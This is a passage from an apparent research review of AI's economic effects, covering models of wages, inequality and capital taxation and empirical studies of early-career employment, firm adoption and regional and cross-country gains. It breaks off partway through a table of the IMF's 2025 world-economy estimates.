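In the high-complementarity scenario, AI strongly increases the demand for those workers. Output rises by about the same amount, but inequality in labour income now increases. The total incomes of low earners fall by 2 per cent, while those of top earners rise by almost 8 per cent.

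The two scenarios have the same displacement, the same fall in the labour share and nearly the same gain in output. They differ only in how the remaining work is valued, but that is enough to reverse the effect on the pay gap between workers. An official who knew both the growth figure and the future labour share would still not know whether the gap was going to widen or narrow. The results show that both outcomes are possible, but they don't show which is more likely.

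The last scenario combines high complementarity with higher productivity. Output rises by 16 per cent and TFP by almost 4 per cent. Everyone gains, from 2 per cent for low earners to almost 14 per cent for high earners, but low earners lose without the productivity boost. Cazzaniga and colleagues chose the size of this boost rather than deriving it from the model. They set it so that workers' productivity would grow by close to 1.5 percentage points more each year for ten years, in line with earlier research.

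An annex to the paper separates the effects of displacement and complementarity, and finds that whether inequality rises or falls depends on where in the income distribution each effect is concentrated. If AI displaces all workers equally but complements mainly the well paid, inequality in labour income and wealth rises. If displacement follows the survey and there is no complementarity, income inequality falls, because high earners lose more from displaced tasks than they gain from capital.

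### Narrower pay gaps and wider wealth gaps

Rockall and colleagues published the full model a year later, with Gini coefficients for wages and wealth. The table gives the total changes, in percentage points for the capital share and in Gini points for inequality. The AI scenarios run from 2014 to 2048.

| Scenario | Capital share | Output | Average wage | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
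| Routine automation, 1980–2014 | +5.5 | +9.6% | +0.2% | +2.05 | +6.89 |
| AI, displacement only | +5.5 | +10.6% | +0.2% | −1.73 | +7.18 |
| AI with complementarity | +5.5 | +10.6% | +0.2% | −0.22 | +7.16 |
| AI with complementarity and higher productivity | +5.5 | +12.2% | +1.6% | −0.22 | +7.16 |
| AI, displacement only, firms choose how much to adopt | +10.2 | +20.7% | −0.5% | −3.91 | +13.67 |

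When displacement is the only effect modelled, AI reduces wage inequality by 1.73 points and increases wealth inequality by 7.18 points. Output grows by more than 10%, but the average wage hardly changes. Most of the gain goes to owners of capital, and some of it replaces worn-out equipment.

The rise in wealth inequality depends closely on the assumed rise in the capital share. In each row, the wealth Gini increases by about 1.3 points for every point of capital share, whichever workers the technology displaces. Rockall and colleagues had no forecast of AI's effect on the capital share, so in most scenarios they used the increase from the earlier period of automation. Any doubt about that assumption also applies to the 7.18 points.

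The fall in wage inequality depends on other assumptions. It occurs because exposed jobs are concentrated among high earners, and complementarity nearly cancels it. In the 2024 staff note, which used an earlier version of the model, strong complementarity made labour income more unequal. Researchers at the same institution, using the same survey, therefore found a rise in inequality with one version and a slight fall with the other. The complementarity index cannot be used to tell which result is right, because it rates job characteristics and does not measure AI's actual effect on pay.

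The model also assumes that workers never become unemployed or move to a different occupation. When AI takes over some of their tasks, they keep their jobs at lower pay. Rockall and colleagues say the model may understate the benefits to workers because it assumes AI creates no new kinds of job. It also treats everyone in an occupation alike, so it cannot show a gap opening between a lawyer who uses AI well and one who does not.

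In the last row of the table, firms no longer use AI wherever it is technically possible, but compare its cost with the wages it would save. They save most on expensive workers, so they adopt much more AI than they did earlier automation, which replaced cheaper labour. Output rises by 20.7 per cent while the average wage falls slightly. For this scenario, Rockall and colleagues assume that the cost of adopting AI falls by 80 per cent between 2014 and 2048, as the price of industrial robots did between 1980 and 2014. If adoption costs fell by 22 per cent a year, the rate Aghion and Bunel cite for computing, the 80 per cent fall would take less than seven years. Reorganising a firm doesn't get cheaper that quickly, but the comparison suggests that 34 years may be too long.

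### The modelled cost of taxing capital

If most of the gain goes to capital, governments could tax capital and share the proceeds. Rockall and colleagues test a 15 per cent tax that the government pays out equally to everyone as a basic income. They compare the result with the untaxed scenario in which firms choose how much AI to adopt.

The tax raises revenue equal to 5.6 per cent of GDP. It lowers the wealth Gini by 3.74 points, and the Gini for wages and basic income together by 3.44. The lowest earners are better off. But output is 26.9 per cent lower and the average wage 11.8 per cent lower, and the average worker is worse off even after receiving the basic income. Wage inequality before the transfer rises slightly, by 0.70 points, because firms adopt less AI in highly paid jobs.

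The tax lowers output by more than AI raises it, so on these figures an economy with both would produce about 12 per cent less than an economy with neither. The tax makes all capital more expensive, including buildings and machines unrelated to AI, and firms replace some of it with labour even where capital would do the work better. The result therefore applies more to a general capital tax than to a policy for AI.

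How much a tax reduces output also depends on how strongly saving responds to the return. Rockall and colleagues take the yearly chance of losing a fortune from Moll and colleagues, who set it so that a rise of a tenth of a percentage point in the return increases the capital stock by about 5 per cent. Moll and colleagues note that much of the evidence points to a weaker response. If the response is weaker, a tax would reduce the capital stock less and would probably reduce output less than the model suggests.

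In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) are more favourable to such taxes. They consider a future in which AI can do every essential task and labour's share of income falls towards zero. They start from the concentration of ownership in the United States, where the Gini coefficient is 42 points for income before redistribution, 75 for wealth and more than 90 for holdings of public stock. Because capital is distributed more unequally than income, a shift of income from wages to capital raises inequality even if nobody's holdings change. They conclude that only policies that share out the income from capital can lastingly reduce inequality in such an economy. They favour giving everyone a stake in capital, or a basic income funded by taxes on capital.

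Their framework deliberately leaves out how savers and firms behave, so it cannot be used to estimate how much a tax would reduce output, as Rockall and colleagues try to do. Moll and colleagues regard the shift of income from wages to capital as a minor cause of inequality compared with higher returns, which let large fortunes grow faster. If they are right, models that hold ownership shares fixed understate how unequal incomes would become.

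### If AI makes skilled work easier

In the IMF model, AI can narrow pay gaps by taking tasks away from high earners. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) propose that AI can instead narrow them by giving low earners access to better jobs. They distinguish three effects of AI on a task: it can make people faster, replace them, or lower the skill required, which they call simplification.

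They first use a long-running US survey of workers to estimate how much a lack of skill reduces productivity. A worker whose skill is one point below what a task requires, on a seven-point scale, is 4.3 per cent less productive at it. They then use language models to rate how far AI could speed up, automate or simplify each task if progress is slow, moderate or rapid. For automated tasks, they adopt Acemoglu's 27 per cent cost saving. Workers in their model can change occupation and learn on the job, neither of which is possible in the IMF's model.

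With moderate progress, the average wage rises by 28 per cent, mostly because of faster work. The ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24 per cent, compared with 13 per cent with slow progress and 33 per cent with rapid progress. The simplification of tasks accounts for this fall, and without it inequality would increase slightly. Simplification also lowers the average wage by about 3 per cent, because people who do easier tasks learn less.

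Simplifying a job can hurt the people who already do it. Architecture and engineering is among the fields that gain the largest share of employment and lose the most in average pay, because more people can now do those jobs. Employment growth in an occupation is therefore a poor guide to whether its workers are better off.

The gain in the average wage is much less certain than the fall in the wage ratio. In their main results, Althoff and Reichardt assume that every worker adopts AI at no cost, although surveys show that less educated workers have been slower to adopt it. Using data on AI use in 2024, they estimate that adoption costs between 22 and 28 per cent of a worker's output, with the highest costs for those who learn most slowly. With these costs included, the wage ratio still falls by 15 per cent, but the gain in the average wage shrinks from 28 per cent to 0.3 per cent. They expect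 adoption costs to decline over time, so the 0.3 per cent figure is closer to a short-run estimate.

Acemoglu's example of a call centre raises a difficulty for this argument, because a centre with a fixed number of calls needs fewer employees once each can handle more of them. In the main version of Althoff and Reichardt's model, demand responds strongly to price. If an occupation's output becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to others, customers buy about 1.6 per cent more of it. They get similar results with a more detailed structure in which demand responds less within industries, but demand is not close to fixed in either version.

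Althoff and Reichardt leave out unemployment and income from capital, so the narrower pay gap in their results is compatible with the wider wealth gap in the IMF model.

### When output rises and some wages fall

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, July 2026) divides workers by role instead of skill or income. Replaceable workers do tasks that AI can also do, such as customer service, translation or routine coding. Builders, such as machine-learning engineers, are needed to produce AI and are also useful elsewhere. The remaining workers, including doctors and teachers, use AI but neither build it nor compete with it.

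Replaceable workers compete directly with AI, so their wages cannot stay above the price of AI that does the same work. As AI gets more productive, its price falls, and their wages fall with it. Builders' wages rise faster than GDP because AI producers and other firms compete for them. The remaining workers' wages rise exactly in line with GDP.

Jackson and Kanik illustrate this with three groups of equal size and equal importance in production, in an economy where only builders can make AI. If AI becomes twice as productive as when firms first found it worth using, their equations give these results:

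| | Change |
|---|---|
| Total output | +4% |
| Builders' wages | +39% |
| Other workers' wages | +4% |
| Replaceable workers' wages | −31% |

Only one group experiences the 4 per cent growth in output. Replaceable workers' wages keep falling as AI improves, unless these workers can also help to produce AI, for example by checking its output. In that case, they all eventually move into that work, and their wages start to rise with GDP again.

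These results appear to contradict Althoff and Reichardt, but much of the conflict depends on which workers AI can replace. A fall in those workers' wages could narrow the overall pay gap if they are mostly well paid, as the British exposure data suggest, but would widen it if they are mostly clerks and call centre staff. The remaining disagreement is about whether AI replaces less skilled workers in a task or helps them do it. Jackson and Kanik treat AI as a perfect substitute for replaceable workers, whereas in Althoff and Reichardt's model AI can simplify tasks, which makes such workers more valuable.

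In their model, replaceable workers who retrain as builders earn more, but retraining does not narrow the relative wage gap for those who remain. As workers retrain, firms produce more AI, its price falls, and the ratio between builders' and replaceable workers' wages stays the same.

Redistribution does not reduce output in Jackson and Kanik's model, under the assumption that people work the same amount whatever they take home. In the example, a tax of 22 per cent on builders' wages would restore replaceable workers' old pay and still leave builders 8 per cent better off than before. As AI improves, the rate needed to do this first rises and later falls, while the rate needed to keep replaceable workers' share of income constant keeps rising. In the IMF model, savers and firms respond to the tax, and output falls by 26.9 per cent.

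The main version of the model has no owners of capital, and all income is wages. Owners appear only in the version where a single company controls AI. The monopolist charges more and sells less, so replaceable workers lose less and builders gain less, but the economy also produces less. Early on, the monopoly's profits are too small to compensate replaceable workers, so the government would have to tax builders too. Later, a tax on profits is enough.

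### When the distribution changes the total

Moll and colleagues note that the distribution of wealth does not affect the size of the economy in their model, a simplification they accept to keep the mathematics manageable. Bayraktar (2026) removes this simplification in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*. In this model, households can move between high and low skill and cannot insure themselves against a fall in skill, so they save as a precaution. Who earns the wages and who owns the profits from automation then affects how much people save, and therefore how much capital the economy has.

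Bayraktar compares two sets of assumptions. In the adverse one, automation replaces much low-skilled work, makes it harder to move up to skilled work and renders existing equipment obsolete, while few households own the profits. Household consumption and the capital stock are both lower than without automation. In the favourable one, productivity gains are stronger, less equipment becomes obsolete and ownership is broader, and output, consumption and capital all rise. For the same amount of automation, all three are substantially higher if automation helps people move up to skilled work instead of pushing them down, even if nothing else changes.

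Bayraktar chose these numbers, rather than estimating them, to show which assumptions matter. A rough comparison with US data on AI adoption, investment, pay and share ownership places the American economy near the boundary between the two cases. If that is right, a forecaster who ignores ownership and retraining could be wrong about whether automation raises or lowers total household consumption.

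## What has been measured among workers and firms

The models differ on whether AI replaces less experienced workers or makes them more valuable, and measurements so far partly support both. In workplace experiments, AI usually raises the output of inexperienced workers most. Yet payroll records show employers hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. These findings are compatible, because an employer may need fewer beginners if each one gets more done.

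### Beginners gain most in experiments

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support staff at a Fortune 500 company that introduced an AI assistant. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that these staff resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 per cent more. If the 15 per cent is a simple average of five equal groups, the other four gained only about 10 per cent on average. Customer satisfaction held steady, and far fewer new employees quit.

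Less skilled or less experienced workers also gained more in other experiments. In a trial with 453 professionals, ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks by about 40 per cent, and the weaker writers gained most. Nearly 5,000 software developers completed 26 per cent more tasks a week with an AI assistant, and junior developers gained more than senior ones. Among 300 translators, the less skilled gained about four times as much as the more skilled. Acemoglu's average saving of 27 per cent per task does not show these differences between workers.

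AI does not help beginners with every task. When consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 for tasks just beyond its abilities, they did worse than without it, because they trusted plausible but wrong answers. In another experiment, people of low ability gained most if they knew their own limits and relied on AI selectively. Experience can also help people use AI well. Fruits and Stout describe accountants who used the software's confidence scores to decide which entries to check, which depends on already knowing the work.

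### Why more output need not mean more pay

A support agent on a fixed salary who resolves 36 per cent more issues earns no more unless the employer raises that salary. The employer has a reason to do so if the agent could get a better offer elsewhere. But if a new recruit with the same software soon works almost as well, the agent is easier to replace and may have less bargaining power despite producing more.

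People who charge by the piece benefit sooner. In the translation experiment, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the AI model cut working time by 12.3 per cent and raised earnings per minute by 16.1 per cent. The time saved would by itself raise earnings per minute by 14 per cent if the price per text were fixed. But in an open market, clients may pay less per text once every translator is faster.

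Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested whether AI had changed pay in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, then compared how these had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for chatbot users and similar non-users. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed gap between the two groups, such as users having always earned more.

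The average effects on earnings, hours and hourly wages were all close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 per cent in either direction. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect in any of the 11 occupations, or among people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains. Eighty-five per cent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent said they took more breaks. Some had new work, such as checking AI output or, for teachers, detecting homework written by AI.

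Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Compared with non-users, they worked more in their newest occupation, by about 4 per cent of a full-time job. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. Multiplying the two figures gives a gain of only about 0.5 per cent in users' average earnings, too small for the study to detect. This may still overstate AI's contribution, since people often change occupation for better pay.

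The Danish records end in December 2024, so they provide little evidence about the more capable AI systems released since. Comparing users with non-users also misses any effect that both groups share. If AI lowered the market price of advertising copy, for example, a copywriter who never used a chatbot could lose as much income as one who used it every day.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

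The most detailed evidence by age comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure, using the task ratings behind Acemoglu's exposure figure.

From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

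The fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in more exposed jobs barely shows in the totals, because that age group makes up less than a tenth of the workforce. Employment grew by 6 per cent in the whole sample and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Even within the age group, total employment fell by only 1.9 per cent, as growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline.

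The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations have not been quitting or losing their jobs more often than before. Base pay has hardly diverged, though the data omit bonuses, overtime and share awards, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to the model. In occupations where people mostly work with it on tasks, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This pattern fits an effect of AI better than a general slump in office work, but the researchers present their results as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

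The gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI should be read with caution, because it shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. But AI is good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect.

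Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. From their peak in mid-2020, they lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed occupations. About 13 of those points were a reversal of the boom, and the other 17 were a drop below their relative position in 2018 and 2019.

The ADP sample contains few very small firms, and national data show a weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official household survey. The 2-point estimate is not distinguishable from zero. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew faster in the household survey. The 19 per cent figure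 is therefore a poor estimate for the economy as a whole.

In a 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue that the data do not show an early effect of AI. One rival explanation is the rise in interest rates, which began in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the 18-point gap did not change when they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. However, their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms.

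A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt people looking for a first job more than those who already have one. The economists Rodgers and Kassens describe such a "low-hire, low-fire" economy. According to Higher Ed Dive, they attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills.

### Unemployment among graduates and experienced workers

Unemployment data from the second half of 2026 are less clear. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that US unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs faster. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, also find that unemployed people from highly exposed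 occupations have become less likely to find work. But the decline was largest among people with stable employment histories, so beginners are not the only ones having difficulty.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates entered the labour market. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result was the same when Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but were not actively looking.

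These results can all be correct because they concern different people. Official surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked does not appear in the unemployment rate for programmers. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop is missing from the payroll data on exposed jobs but counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data. The Dallas Fed concluded in January 2026 that fewer young people were moving straight into exposed jobs from outside the labour force, and that this explained most of the fall in young people's employment in those jobs. That fall need not raise unemployment if they find other work or stay in education.

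### What happened at firms that adopted AI

Firms that adopt AI differ from others in many ways, so a simple comparison can mislead. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied the coding assistant GitHub Copilot at 5,414 multinational firms, which employ 38 per cent of US programmers. Early adopters were larger and were already hiring more before Copilot launched. Raymond and Dillon therefore used the timing of the firms' software purchasing cycles. These cycles were set in advance and led some firms to consider Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

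Among firms that adopted Copilot because of such a review, quarterly hiring of technical staff was 29 per cent lower after a year. Demand shifted towards experienced people and towards roles that combine coding with design. Raymond and Dillon found no effect on departures or on the total number of technical staff. If departures stay the same, lower hiring must eventually reduce the total, but this can be hard to see at first. At a firm that normally recruits 3 per cent of its technical staff each quarter, a 29 per cent cut in hiring is equivalent to less than 1 per cent of the staff per quarter.

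In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment of early-career workers fell in exposed occupations. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, and encouragement had no effect on hiring. The results may differ because a purchased coding tool can change a programmer's work more than permission to use a chatbot can. The Danish data also cover only the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

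*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (October 2026), reports that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but that fewer contracts have ended too. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. The number of employees alone therefore does not show the change in who gets hired.

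### Pay, experience and wage level

American pay data show how an average near zero can combine gains and losses. In the Dallas Fed article *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis reports that US employment has grown by about 2.5 per cent overall since autumn 2022 but fallen by 1 per cent in the tenth of industries most exposed to AI. Average weekly wages in those industries rose by 8.5 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent nationwide. In computer systems design, employment fell by 5 per cent and wages rose by 16.7 per cent.

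Part of a rise in a firm's average pay may come from a change in who works there. Suppose a firm employs four juniors at $50,000 and six seniors at $100,000, so that average pay is $80,000. If two juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises 9 per cent to $87,500, though nobody has had a raise.

Across 205 occupations, Davis finds no overall relationship between AI exposure and wage growth. He then separates occupations by their experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners. The table shows how annual wage growth changes with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, roughly the difference between an average occupation and a clearly more exposed one.

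| Experience premium | Change in annual wage growth |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 percentage points |
| 40 per cent (the median) | −0.05 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Higher than in 90 per cent of occupations | +0.20 points |

Davis's explanation is that AI replaces textbook knowledge, while knowledge gained through experience becomes more valuable. If experience adds little in an occupation, AI can compete with everyone in it. The differences are small, but if they lasted ten years, wages in the top row would be nearly 3 per cent lower and those in the bottom row about 2 per cent higher than without the additional exposure.

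In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study by the asset manager Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) report much larger losses. They compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and find that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in those that use AI most, with no effect on employment. The fall was 10.7 per cent in the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3 per cent for service workers, while top earners saw no significant change. They estimate a total loss of $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. A loss of that size is hard to reconcile with the ADP data, which show a change in employment but little change in base pay. Few low-paid service jobs use AI heavily, so the 24.3 per cent figure probably depends on a few occupations.

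Exposure to AI generally rises with pay. *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* (Monroe, 2025) finds this pattern in the United States, though it depends on how people use AI. Blockchain News reports that an Anthropic study found the most exposed quarter of workers earn 47 per cent more on average and are more likely to be women. Exposure also rises with income in the British household data that the IMF used.

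But the average includes some badly paid jobs that are highly exposed, such as bank teller, file clerk, bookkeeping clerk and receptionist. In occupations with few graduates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the employment gap extends to workers up to age 30, so a few years of experience may protect these workers less than it protects graduates. They also find that employment falls more on average for young women than for young men, because more women work in the highly exposed jobs that are shrinking.

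### Large and small firms

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports from Census Bureau data that about 18 per cent of US firms were using AI at the end of 2025. In a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, the figure was 69 per cent, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

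Besides differences in questions and countries, the measured adoption rate depends heavily on whether a survey counts firms equally or weights them by size. For example, in an economy with 90 firms of five people and ten firms of 500, if only the ten large firms use AI, the adoption rate is 10 per cent of firms, but those firms employ 92 per cent of workers. A forecaster estimating how much output AI affects needs a rate weighted by output or employment, while a ministry concerned about small businesses needs the unweighted rate.

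AI use within firms also varies. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. Executives reported larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure. In Denmark, firms of all sizes were equally likely to encourage chatbot use, but larger firms more often bought their own versions. Where employers offered encouragement, a company chatbot and training, 28 per cent of workers used AI daily, compared with 7 per cent where they offered none of these.

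Small firms may also gain in ways that these surveys miss. In an OECD survey that Fruits and Stout cite, 31 per cent of small and medium-sized firms in seven countries used generative AI by 2024, and 83 per cent of those firms reported no change in staffing. Another study they describe found that after ChatGPT's release, more first-time founders started businesses, and their teams were smaller. ADP's sample of established firms would miss the jobs in these new businesses, so it could overstate the loss of junior work.

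### Why the studies disagree

Carollo, Crane and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve Board in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) and judged AI's effects on the labour market to be small and somewhat mixed. They see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. They also consider AI's effect on total productivity small so far, because the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, before several of the studies in the table appeared.

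| Study | Comparison | Data up to | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Chatbot users with non-users; workplaces that encourage AI with others | December 2024 | No effect above 2% on pay or hours |
| Edlich and Slok | Occupations with high and low AI use | 2025 | Lower wage growth, mainly for low earners |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young workers in more and less exposed jobs | June 2026 | Employment 19% lower in exposed jobs |
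| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates with older graduates and young non-graduates | August 2026 | No significant rise in unemployment |
| Raymond and Dillon | Firms that adopted Copilot after a scheduled review with others | One year after adoption | 29% less technical hiring |

Estimates of AI's effect depend most on the comparison group. Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations can overstate the effect, because the estimate includes anything else that affects the two groups differently, such as interest rates or remote work, unless the researchers can adjust for it. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can understate the effect, because AI can also reduce hiring at firms without it. Such a firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer soon, or because a competitor with AI has taken its customers. The effect then appears in both groups and cancels out.

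Results also depend on the starting date, since exposed jobs look worse compared with the boom of 2020 than with 2019. Some exposure measures rate what AI could do in a job, while others use records of what people ask one company's model to do. Fruits and Stout cite a study in which industries more exposed to AI gained both jobs and pay, especially for younger and more educated workers. Roles that AI could directly replace declined in the same study, but an industry total would combine those losses with the gains.

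Even a precisely estimated average effect of zero can include gains and losses that cancel out. If a tenth of Danish chatbot users had lost 10 per cent of their pay and the rest had gained just over 1 per cent, the average change would still have been zero. Humlum and Vestergaard checked many groups and found no such pattern, but their checks would miss gains and losses within an occupation that were unrelated to the characteristics they examined.

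### Using the results in a forecast

The workplace experiments are the most direct source for the saving per task, and a forecaster could use separate values for beginners and experienced staff instead of one average. But the experiments cannot be used to forecast wages, and they cover only the tasks that researchers tested. The writing and customer-support studies also used AI models that are now several years old.

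Raymond and Dillon's 29 per cent figure is the closest to a measured effect of adoption on hiring. A forecast could use it for programmers at large firms, but applying it to teachers or small shops would be a guess. The Danish result limits how large a pay change a forecast for similar workers should show in its first two years, but it has little bearing on the tenth.

The ADP figures are better for testing a model than for supplying its inputs, because no one knows how much of the gap AI caused. A model with separate age groups should be able to produce a gap that comes from fewer hires, with little change in base pay. The IMF model could not, because in it AI changes only pay. Davis's estimates could help set how pay responds in jobs with different returns to experience, once the effect of staffing changes is removed. Edlich and Slok's wage losses need checking against payroll records before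 a forecaster relies on them.

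## Differences between regions and countries

A national forecast weights each region by its output and each person by their income, and a world forecast weights each country by its output.

### Why place matters as well as occupation

Two bookkeepers with the same skills can fare very differently depending on where they live, partly because local industries differ. Finance has far more tasks exposed to AI than farming, so a financial centre has more to gain from AI than a farming district, and more jobs at risk. Job losses also affect other local businesses. When a bank closes its back office in a small town, nearby cafés lose customers, and the bookkeeper who does the cafés' accounts may lose work without being replaced by AI.

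AI adoption also differs between regions. Two regions with identical industries will gain different amounts if firms in one have better internet connections or more employees who can set up the software.

The income from a gain may also go to people elsewhere, such as shareholders in another region. Which country receives it depends heavily on who supplies the AI. Quach and Huang (2026), in *AI-as-a-Service*, studied the ASEAN+3 economies (South-East Asia, China, Japan and South Korea), most of which buy access to the most advanced AI from a few foreign providers. Suppose a bank in such a country saves $100 of staff time and pays a foreign provider $30 for the AI. The fee is an import, so the saving adds at most $70 to the country's GDP. If foreigners own the bank and it keeps the saving as profit, the $70 still counts in GDP, but residents receive only the tax on it.

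Finally, Hulten's theorem assumes that displaced workers find equally productive work, but that work may be in another city or country, and moving is hard. A homeowner in a town that is losing jobs has to sell cheaply and buy where houses are expensive, and someone who wants to move to another country needs a visa. A national forecast can therefore be correct in the long run even if people in one town are worse off for years.

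### One national gain from two regions

Suppose a country has a city region that produces 60 per cent of GDP and a rural region that produces the rest. The table applies the OECD's formula to each region, with a saving of 30 per cent per task.

| | City region | Rural region | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Tasks exposed to AI | 60% | 30% | 48% |
| Increase in adoption, percentage points | 50 | 20 | 38 |
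| Gain in output | 9.0% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| Gain in residents' income, if city residents own a third of the rural gain | 9.4% | 1.2% | 6.1% |

The national gain is 0.60 × 9.0 + 0.40 × 1.8, or 6.1 per cent. A forecaster who had only the national averages for exposure and adoption would calculate 0.30 × 0.48 × 0.38, or 5.5 per cent. This is too low because the region with more exposed tasks also adopts AI faster, and averaging the inputs first ignores that connection. Regional data can therefore make the national forecast more accurate, as well as show how the gain is divided between regions.

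The gap in this example arises because rural firms adopt AI more slowly and because the city has industries that gain more from it. If rural firms adopted AI as quickly as city firms, the rural gain would rise from 1.8 to 4.5 per cent. The city would still be 4.5 percentage points ahead because of its industries, and faster rural broadband would not close that gap.

### The IMF's estimates of April 2024

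In a chapter of the IMF's April 2024 *World Economic Outlook*, Li, Maggi and colleagues (2024) published early estimates of the productivity gains from AI by country. They put the gains at 0.9 to 1.5 per cent a year for the United Kingdom, a range the British government has since cited, and at 0.1 to 0.8 per cent a year for the world over a decade.

The British range comes from the two high-complementarity scenarios of the IMF's household model. Their output gains of almost 10 and 16 per cent, spread over ten years, equal 0.9 and 1.5 per cent a year. The range therefore appears to measure output, including the effect of additional capital, rather than total factor productivity.

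Li and colleagues expect many poorer countries to gain less than half as much as Britain, partly because fewer of their workers have jobs that AI is likely to enhance. The table shows the share of workers whose jobs are highly exposed to AI, and the share whose jobs are also highly complementary to it.

| | Highly exposed | Highly exposed and highly complementary |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60% | 27% |
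| Emerging markets | 40% | 16% |
| Low-income countries | 26% | 8% |

Low-income countries have a smaller share of jobs exposed to AI, so it threatens less of their employment. But only about three in ten of their exposed jobs are highly complementary to AI, compared with more than four in ten in advanced economies.

The same chapter considers *convergence*, the tendency of poorer countries to grow faster than richer ones and so catch up. Economists test for it by comparing countries' growth rates with their initial income per head. Li and colleagues find that poorer countries were catching up between 2008 and 2019, but stopped after the pandemic. The IMF's ordinary forecasts showed no convergence up to 2028, and adding the estimated effects of AI widened the gap between rich and poor countries. Convergence accounts for most of the decline in world inequality over the past two decades, although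 most of the inequality that remains is within countries.

### The 2025 model of the world economy

A year later, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, replaced the rough world range with a model in which countries trade with each other. They first estimate how much AI raises TFP in each place:

*TFP gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure ÷ the same product for the benchmark country) × access*

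Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is 1 if a country can freely obtain AI chips, data and software, and less if it cannot. The model then calculates how investment, trade and exchange rates respond. The table gives the rise in output after ten years for a low and a high benchmark.

| | Share of world GDP | Preparedness | Output, low case | Output, high case |
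|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.1% | 0.77 | +1.8% | +5.4% |
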